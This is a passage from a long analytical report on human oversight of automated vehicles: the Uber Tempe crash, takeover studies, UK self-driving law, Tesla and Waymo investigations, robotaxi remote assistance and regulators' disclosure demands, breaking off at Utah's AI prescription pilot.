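The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. Instead, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not allow for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crossing might intend to cross. Uber knew that people did this, but it relied on its operators to deal with it and trained them using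 motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

The brakes stayed off because of a rule for emergencies. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to slow by more than 7 metres per second squared, or to change its deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay to prevent violent braking for hazards that did not exist. The operator got no signal when the delay began. When it ended, the software would brake to its limit only if that would avoid the collision completely. Full braking could not, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

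Removing the delay alone would not have been enough. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking within both limits starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35, because braking force could build only slowly. Uber later raised the second limit to 20, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to about 24 mph.

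The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber kept the brakes under a single controller, as EASA would want, but in some respects it chose the weaker one. In Volvo's simulations, the car with its factory system on avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit Herzberg at under 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but the British group Thatcham Research repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

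### What the operator was doing

An inward-facing camera showed that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and on the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no activity.

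The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times.

Uber's operator could still respond to a warning. Earlier in the trip, she took control three seconds after the system sounded an alert and disengaged. When the car crashed, the alert had sounded only a fifth of a second earlier, too late for her to do anything. Uber's design required her to notice the hazard without help.

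### How the board divided the causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

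Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat at the wheel, and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made recording simpler, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to record events. She also no longer had a colleague who might have seen the hazard, or whose presence might have discouraged her from watching television.

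Uber's cameras recorded every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone had reported a colleague. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine and retrained nine. Because supervisors checked so rarely, the true number was probably higher. Nobody appears to have reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received a bonus for her performance in late 2017. Uber based the bonus on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road.

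Arizona also relied on the person in the seat. An order the governor issued 17 days before the crash required companies to submit a written safety statement only if they tested cars with nobody inside. California reviewed applications for tests with or without a person on board.

The board's ranking of causes is debatable, because its own report describes people as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, which makes the operator's lapse partly a predictable result of the job. But Vasquez was streaming a television show, which is much harder to excuse than growing drowsy. The fairest reading is that Vasquez broke a clear rule, and that Uber had removed nearly every safeguard that could have protected Herzberg from an operator who did so.

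Uber's later changes support this reading. When it resumed tests in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's braking active and stopped holding back its own system's braking. A new camera sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The software also kept an object's history after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the point of impact, though its engineers already knew which situation it had to handle.

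### What happened in court

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty* reports. According to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

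Uber faced no criminal charge, after an Arizona prosecutor announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Criminal accountability therefore fell entirely on the operator, who had the least say in how the car braked, how many people sat in it and who checked the videos. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to a rival, Aurora.

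### When the driver may look away

At level 3, the next step up, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. Responding to an alarm is easier than watching for a rare failure, but the driver has to take over in a situation they have not been following.

Researchers usually study this in simulators. In a 2013 experiment at the Technical University of Munich, Christian Gold and colleagues placed an obstacle in the lane ahead and gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning. Drivers with five seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. A fast response can therefore mean that the driver grabbed the wheel without checking the next lane.

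In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car when there is no emergency. They had 26 people travel on a simulated motorway at 70 mph, sometimes while reading, and asked them to take back control when they felt ready. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They took longer when they had been reading, and their times varied more.

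A 2019 review by Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, close to the three seconds that Vasquez took. Drivers were slower if they had been holding a phone or tablet or doing something that occupied their eyes. They were faster if the situation was urgent, if the request used sound or vibration, or if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. The last result suggests that laboratory averages underestimate the takeover time of a driver whose car has not issued a request for months. Conditions that raised the average also made takeover times more variable, which matters because a car has to be safe even with its slowest user.

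UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts to stop by itself. That is well above the average takeover time, but too short for the slowest drivers in the 2017 experiment, who had no reason to hurry. In ten seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h. It must recognise the limit of its operational domain that far ahead, and handle anything more sudden without the driver. A level 3 car therefore needs much of the ability of a level 4 car.

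### The British rule: a car drives itself or it does not

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent several years studying who should be legally responsible when a car does some or all of the driving. In a joint report in January 2022, they recommended that the law distinguish only between cars that drive themselves and cars that do not, instead of using the engineers' levels of automation. Under their proposal, a car does not count as driving itself if someone has to monitor it and be ready to intervene at once, however much of the steering and braking it does, and that person is legally the driver. If nobody has to monitor the car, the person at the wheel should not be prosecuted for how it drives.

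Their reasons were partly about fairness and partly about psychology. They thought it unreasonable to tell people they may stop watching and then blame them for what they failed to see. According to its official notes, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* largely follows their recommendations.

The UK government must authorise a car before it counts as self-driving. The authorisation covers particular features, not the whole car. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, it must specify how each feature is switched on and off, and where and in what circumstances the car can drive itself. A car could therefore be authorised to drive itself on motorways but not in town.

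When the feature is on, the person at the wheel becomes a "user-in-charge", which the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it. If the car runs a red light, the user commits no offence. But this immunity covers only the way the car is driven. *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the part of the act that creates the immunity, excludes the driver's condition and qualifications, so a user who is drunk or has no licence gets no protection. PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) explains that the user also remains responsible for keeping the car roadworthy and for resuming control when the car requires it.

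Under the act, a takeover request is a "transition demand". It starts a transition period, and the user keeps the immunity until the period ends. After that, a user who ignored the demand is responsible for the driving again, even if they are still reading. A user who takes over and crashes commits no offence if the car caused the danger and the user then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in that position. This could apply if the car had moved too close to a lorry and the user hit it a second after taking over.

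The other party is the "authorised self-driving entity", which CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* says will usually be the manufacturer or developer. It is responsible for how the car drives, and SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* notes that a public register must name it. Regulators can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information. Arizona had no equivalent in 2018, but the act would not have protected Vasquez, because her job was to monitor the car and intervene, which makes her a driver under the British rule.

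The single line makes clear to drivers whether they have to watch the road. It is less helpful during the transition period, when the car is still driving but the person must prepare to take over. For those few seconds, the intermediate state that the commissions wanted to eliminate still exists. The length of the period matters a great deal, and the takeover experiments show that it is hard to choose one that suits everybody. These protections did not take effect when the act became law in May 2024. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole act in force in the second half of 2027.

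### Cameras that watch the driver

Until cars can drive themselves, carmakers have to keep drivers watching the road. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016 involving Tesla's Autopilot, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to sense whether drivers were paying attention. Five replied, and in 2020 the board complained that Tesla had not.

Early systems checked only for a slight force on the steering wheel, which a driver can supply without looking at the road. Newer ones use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add warnings and controls to Autopilot, though it said it disagreed with the regulator's analysis. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has had to warn a distracted driver, whether or not the car can steer itself. Above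 50 km/h, the warning must come after the driver has been looking in the wrong place for about 3.5 seconds.

In Tempe, such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving Vasquez very little time to look up, understand the scene and brake. But it would also have sounded during the 26.5-second glance on the previous lap, and several more times before the crash. It would have helped mainly by interrupting the habit early, especially if a supervisor also received a report. A private driver has no supervisor, so the car has to enforce the rule itself, for example by disabling automated steering for the rest of the trip. A camera also cannot detect whether someone facing the road is thinking about it.

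### Investigations of Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the best-known system of this kind. It can drive through towns as well as on motorways, but it is a level 2 system, so the driver remains responsible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has several open investigations into FSD.

In October 2024 NHTSA began to examine how Tesla's FSD performs in fog, glare and other conditions that obscure its cameras. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall, to find out whether the system detects that its view has worsened and alerts the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. Tesla has updated the software, but according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation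 after additional crashes*, the update might have prevented only three of the nine.

A second investigation covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists offences such as driving through red lights. Tesla asked for more time to answer the agency's questions. According to CBT News, it argued that there was a lot of material and that several investigations at once raised the risk of incomplete answers.

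Reports of fatal crashes have continued. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a collision that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three further cases from federal filings. In both reports, redactions in the records limit what the public can learn. A system reported as "engaged" may not have been driving at the moment of the crash, because US rules require a report if it was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, and the driver may have taken over since. In July 2026, NTSB investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in one fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes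 since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), and in each one investigators have to establish whether the driver or the system was in control when the car crashed.

Tesla's broader reply is that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an article by a persistent critic of the company, disputes this. It counts 414 crashes off the motorway in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, 186 per cent more than a year earlier, and argues that crashes have grown faster than the distance driven. Part of the rise may come from a shift towards city streets, where driving is harder. Neither figure measures how well the car drives alone, because a human supervised every mile and may have prevented crashes that the software would have caused.

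### Makers retreat from level 3

In 2026 the European carmakers that had led in introducing level 3 pulled back from it. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that BMW plans to stop offering its level 3 system in the 7 Series and improve its level 2 systems instead. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, declared its version ready in February 2025 but later shelved it because of cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand. Stellantis replied that the technology was still available but acknowledged that no customer had been able to buy it.

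Mercedes has made the same choice. Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* reports that the company is dropping level 3 from new American cars because it proved too limited in real conditions, and that it expects fully autonomous cars no earlier than 2030. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* describes the withdrawal by Mercedes and BMW as temporary. After a trial in San Francisco, Langness (2026) reports in *Mercedes Finally Let Us Drive Its Answer To Tesla FSD* that Mercedes is promoting MB.Drive Assist Pro as a system that takes the driver from door to door. It works in many more places than the level 3 system did, but the driver must supervise it throughout.

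A level 3 system needs backup sensors and controls, extensive testing and a maker willing to accept legal risk, yet its owner can use it only on certain roads in certain conditions. A level 2 system can work almost anywhere, and the driver is responsible for watching for its mistakes. Makers can also sell it by subscription and improve it with updates. Capgemini, a consultancy, expects the market for driver assistance to grow from $24 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in the early 2030s.

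As level 2 systems improve, drivers have less to do and fewer errors to catch, but they are still accountable for every one. A software update can also change overnight which errors a car makes, so a driver who learned where the old version needed help may watch for the wrong ones.

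## Robotaxis: remote helpers and what companies disclose about them

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. When its software cannot determine how to proceed, for example at an unusual road closure, the car can send a question to a person in an office, possibly on another continent. Companies call this remote assistance. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator. It provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Neither Waymo nor its main rivals will publish how often their cars need human help.

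### How a car asks for help

Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares remote helpers to dispatchers, who give a truck driver information but leave the driving to the driver. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and its letter is one of seven that companies sent to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in early 2026. The letters describe roughly the same procedure:

1. The car recognises that it is unsure, and usually slows down or stops.
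2. It sends a helper a view from its outside cameras, with a question or a plan to approve.
3. The helper answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays or refuses.
5. If the car still cannot move, the company sends a crew to fetch it.

Motional, a robotaxi developer, gives the example of a blocked pick-up area, where a helper might suggest two lane changes to get past the obstruction instead of waiting for it to clear. At Waymo, a car that requests help stays in control while it waits, and it usually resolves the question before a helper replies. It sometimes sends a request even when it could confidently continue. Waymo's software routes each request to an available helper with the right certificate, since the tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting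 a way around an obstacle. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the helper then waits for a request from another car.

This arrangement avoids the worst feature of the job in Tempe, where the operator had to watch a car that rarely required her to intervene. A Waymo helper answers specific questions and does not have to monitor anything. But only the car's software can trigger a request for help. If it interprets a scene wrongly but with high confidence, it will not send a request, and no helper will be watching.

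### Advising a car and driving it

California law distinguishes two jobs. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time from outside the vehicle. A remote assistant gives information or advice, or sets the car a new goal, and the car does the driving. Waymo and Tesla give their staff different powers:

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | The car | The car or a passenger |
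| Usual help | Answering questions and suggesting paths | Giving advice, changing the route, or nudging the car a short way forward or back |
| Direct control | None in normal service; a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | A last resort, starting at 2 mph or less and limited to 10 mph |
| What the car can refuse | Any advice | Direct control, which it must first grant |
| Where helpers work | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Texas and California |

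Waymo told Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used its 2 mph tool outside training. Only a senior team in the United States may use it, and the same team deals with collisions and the police. Tesla says direct control lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for its own staff or a fire crew to arrive. That is an advantage, but intruders could also target the system that lets a car accept steering commands from outside. Aurora designed its trucks so that nobody, inside or outside the company, can drive them remotely.

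Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public reply released on the same day as the company's letter, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who monitor a flight from start to finish. Waymo's helpers respond to individual requests, and the car can use or reject their advice.

This accurately describes who turns the wheel, but it is less convincing about who has authority, because a helper's answer can determine whether the car moves at all. May Mobility, which runs small driverless fleets, is more candid about this. Its helpers can approve choices that take a vehicle "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior". A helper who can permit a manoeuvre the car may not make alone holds part of the authority over it, much like the approver in Feng and colleagues' scheme.

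### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote helpers to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which it describes as the first detailed examination of the subject. All seven companies rely on remote helpers, and all refused to disclose how often the helpers intervene.

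Waymo called the number of requests a trade secret and argued that it would mislead people, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility wrote that companies measure assistance differently, so their numbers are not comparable. These are fair objections to a raw count, but Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan. That question avoids most of Waymo's objection, and no company answered it either. Motional came closest to giving a trend. It said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent now. This shows that the cars got better at passing obstacles, but without the total number of interactions, it does not show how much help they still need.

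Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that there are many "human components behind the scenes". He thinks being open about such limits would earn companies more trust and help passengers judge what the cars can do. Passengers can hardly calibrate their trust in a service without knowing how much it depends on people.

Markey's office also compared how long messages take to travel between a car and a helper. Waymo reported a median of 150 milliseconds each way for helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Nuro reported 200. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds to reach the helper and 80 to return. May Mobility's delay averaged 100 to 140 milliseconds but could reach as much as 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving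 dangerous, but they acknowledge that no research has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

These differences are small when a helper is giving advice. If the helper takes five seconds to study a picture and answer, the whole exchange takes 5.3 seconds from Arizona and 5.5 from the Philippines. The wait for a free helper can be much longer. Markey had asked for the average and worst-case time until a person begins handling a request, but most of the figures he received covered only transmission. Waymo added that an answer arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average, but gave no worst case.

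Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with helpers overseas. About half of its helpers work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, although Waymo trains them in local American road rules and tests them for each type of request. Markey's office considers a foreign licence no substitute for an American one, and warns that work done abroad may fall under foreign laws on data and security. The licensing concern is reasonable because traffic law differs between countries, but the best-documented mistake by a Waymo helper was made by a helper in Michigan.

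### A wrong answer in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car passed one in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. Its findings are preliminary.

The school bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction in clear daylight and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. In all,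 six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

All the companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. There is some evidence that cars can do this when their own sensors detect the danger. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Cars are much less able to reject a wrong answer when they ask for a fact they cannot establish themselves, as the car in Austin did, because they have much less to check the answer against.

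The car could still have given the answer less weight. Suppose it put the chance of an active school bus at 70 per cent, and helpers get such questions wrong once in 20 times. After a "no", the chance should fall to

0.70 × 0.05 / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11

Saving a minute does not justify an 11 per cent chance of driving past children as they board. If a second helper also answered "no", the chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent, provided the two made their mistakes independently. They might not if both saw the same poor picture. These numbers are invented, but they show why a car should need stronger evidence to take the riskier action than to stay where it is.

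The NTSB has not yet explained the helper's mistake. Markey's office raised a missing American licence and a slow connection as possible causes. The helper's location makes a missing licence less likely and rules out an overseas link, but the connection could still have been poor. The contents of the picture and the time the helper spent looking at it may matter more, particularly as Waymo measures its helpers on handling time as well as correctness.

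### Seventy helpers for three thousand cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo disclosed both numbers in a letter that also listed the ratio of helpers to cars among its trade secrets.

If each call takes a minute, 70 helpers can answer 4,200 calls an hour, or 1.4 per car. Suppose each car normally needs help once every two hours. The fleet then makes 1,500 calls an hour, which keeps the helpers busy about a third of the time, and nearly every car gets an answer at once.

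Suppose the traffic lights fail in a city with 1,000 of the cars, and each of those cars needs help after every ten minutes of driving. If no car had to wait for help, those 1,000 would make almost 5,500 calls an hour, while the other 2,000 cars still make about 1,000. The helpers can answer only 4,200, so a queue forms. It eventually stops growing because waiting cars make no new requests. The helpers can then answer about 3,200 calls an hour from the affected city, or one per car about every 19 minutes. Each car there spends ten of those minutes driving, one getting help and nearly eight waiting, so almost half of the city's 1,000 cars are standing still at any moment. If all requests share one queue, cars in unaffected cities also wait about eight minutes for each answer.

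The result depends heavily on the assumption that each call takes a minute. At 30 seconds per call, the helpers could answer 8,400 calls an hour, and there would be little or no queue. Waymo's statement that exchanges last only seconds suggests an even higher capacity. But not every helper is certified for every kind of request, so fewer than 70 may be able to answer when all the cars need the same kind of help. Like the one imaginary operator in the 2021 grid competition, a pool of real helpers has limited attention, and the company discovers that limit when many cars need help for the same reason.

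### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sometimes sent a helper a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars handled the outage at first, but by evening more of them were meeting dark signals and their requests overloaded the system. Cars then stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

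The 7,000 crossings alone do not explain the backlog, because 70 helpers could have handled a one-minute call for every crossing in 100 minutes. The requests must have arrived very close together, taken longer than a minute or gone to a much smaller group of helpers. Waymo refers to a "concentrated spike". Stanford CIS, the internet and society centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that some cars also blocked one another. In that situation, a car may stay stuck after a helper answers its question correctly, until another car has moved.

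During a power cut, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Other accounts give this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car may have stopped several times. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation that had caused the power cut.

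Waymo's telephone line for emergency services failed at the same time. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one waited 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear its cars from the streets. Waymo paused its robotaxi service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It has since given the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. The company therefore dealt with a shortage of human attention partly by letting the cars decide more on their own. This is probably right for a dead traffic light, where the rule is simple and waiting also causes harm. It would be a poor response to uncertainty about school buses, because a person loses the chance to correct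 a car that stops requesting confirmation.

Officials had trouble finding out what had happened. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a state hearing in January, a Waymo representative mentioned only a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. At a city hearing on 2 March, the company apologised but declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it had per helper, or when it would have more capacity. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars would respond properly to an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power and the mobile network together, leaving the cars unable to reach a helper.

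### What an incomplete account cost Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had been Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023, after its cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, it agreed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then began its fallback maneuver of pulling over and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. That maneuver is safe only if the car can detect what is underneath it.

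The California State Assembly paper reports that the DMV took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to carry passengers in the state without a driver. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise paid another $500,000 in a federal criminal case after admitting to filing a false report. Both sums were small compared with the loss of its robotaxi business, which General Motors stopped funding and which never reopened.

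The dragging was serious enough that Cruise could have lost its permit for that alone, so nobody can say how much the missing information contributed. In a roughly comparable case, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign in California in 2021, and the DMV revoked the company's driverless permit. Pony.ai corrected the faulty code immediately and had permission to test with a safety driver by late 2022. But nobody had been hurt, which made the crash much easier for the DMV to forgive.

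A company that withholds the dragging from the DMV hides the failure that the agency needs to judge. The seven companies that openly refused to give Senator Markey commercial data did something much less serious. But a regulator who relies on a company's own video and logs has to trust the company to hand over all of them, so each refusal is harder to dismiss.

### Recalls, updates and crews

A robotaxi company owns its fleet, so it can update every car without waiting for private owners. In American law, a recall is the formal correction of a safety defect, and for robotaxis it often means new software. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past children getting off. On 10 December, Waymo notified the agency of a recall to update 3,067 vehicles. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal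 passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the recall. A month later, on 12 January, a car stopped, but a helper in Michigan gave it the wrong answer and it drove on. Another incident followed two days later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concludes that the recall did not fully solve the problem, and expects the NTSB to take one to two years to finish its final report. Because a helper's mistake can send a stopped car on, maintenance has to include the helpers' training, the wording of the questions and the quality of the pictures. Waymo retrains its helpers every six months and suspends their certificates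 immediately after a mistake until they complete further training. That may correct an individual, but if the question or picture was poor, the next helper could make the same mistake.

Construction zones have proved just as difficult. After several incidents in May 2026, California restricted Waymo's freeway service. The company made corrections and gradually restored the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate case, a car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV declared the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according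 to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its other services continue, and specialists now sit behind the wheel during freeway tests.

Waymo reports that its cars have had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles to June 2026. Reimer cautions that the software keeps changing, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. The figure is also a poor measure of problems such as construction closures and blocked ambulances, which can endanger people even when the car isn't in a collision.

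Much of the upkeep is physical. Mechanics, cleaners and charging staff work at the depots, and roadside crews or tow trucks collect cars that remote helpers cannot move. During the power cut, Waymo's crews and tow trucks made 62 retrievals, and emergency workers moved two more cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Sending 60 tow trucks through a gridlocked city takes the company longer than adding computer capacity, which it can do within minutes.

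### Police, fire crews and the rules in late 2026

Police officers and firefighters have to deal with robotaxis, though they are not customers and cannot easily communicate with the cars. Waymo says it had trained more than 25,000 officers and firefighters by the end of 2025. A firefighter can phone the company and ask a remote helper to move a car, but a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department told the March hearing that crews cannot always get through and that helpers sometimes fail to move the car. City officials complained that firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo agreed that the city relied too much on firefighters, but would not commit to connecting its software to the city's alerts about areas to avoid.

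California now requires much of this. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. Officials can close an area electronically, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

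In California, remote assistants need training, certification and a valid driving licence, and must be able to stop the car and follow an emergency worker's instructions. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies these requirements to commercial services as well as tests. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep its remote assistants in the Philippines. Markey's office found no federal standards for this work, but there is a voluntary industry guide. TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, confirmed in 2025 that Waymo followed it.

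Police can now issue a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, which makes the company accountable rather than a passenger or helper, but the notice carries no specified penalty. The same rules gave the DMV more useful powers. It can now restrict a company's fleet size, area, hours or type of road, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the whole permit. The November freeway ban shows the value of a narrower restriction, because it left Waymo's service on city streets running.

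The rules require companies to answer an emergency official within 30 seconds, but the published summaries mention no such limit for a car that is blocking the road while it waits for help, and no minimum number of helpers. Companies must report each "immobilization", defined as a stop in a traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for advice and then drives on does not count. Of the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut, perhaps 60 would have counted. The state has also dropped its reports on how often test cars left autonomous mode, and the reports that replace them do not include how often a car asks for help.

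## Medicine: prescribing and reading scans with less supervision

Utah lets several companies' AI systems do medical work that the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The companies must report how often the AI passed a case to a doctor and how often doctors agreed with the AI. California does not collect similar figures on how often robotaxis need human help.

Utah plans to withdraw the doctors' checks in stages, much as the chemical plant in Yokkaichi withdrew its operators' checks. Better evidence about what happens when people check less comes from other countries. A large Swedish trial tested breast screening in which one radiologist, instead of the usual two, read most scans, and a Polish study examined how well doctors worked without AI once they had become used to it.

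### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside a state rule for one company, initially for up to 12 months, to find out whether the rule should change. The agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement. In October 2025, both signed one with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Its AI began handling prescription renewals for Utah residents in January 2026.

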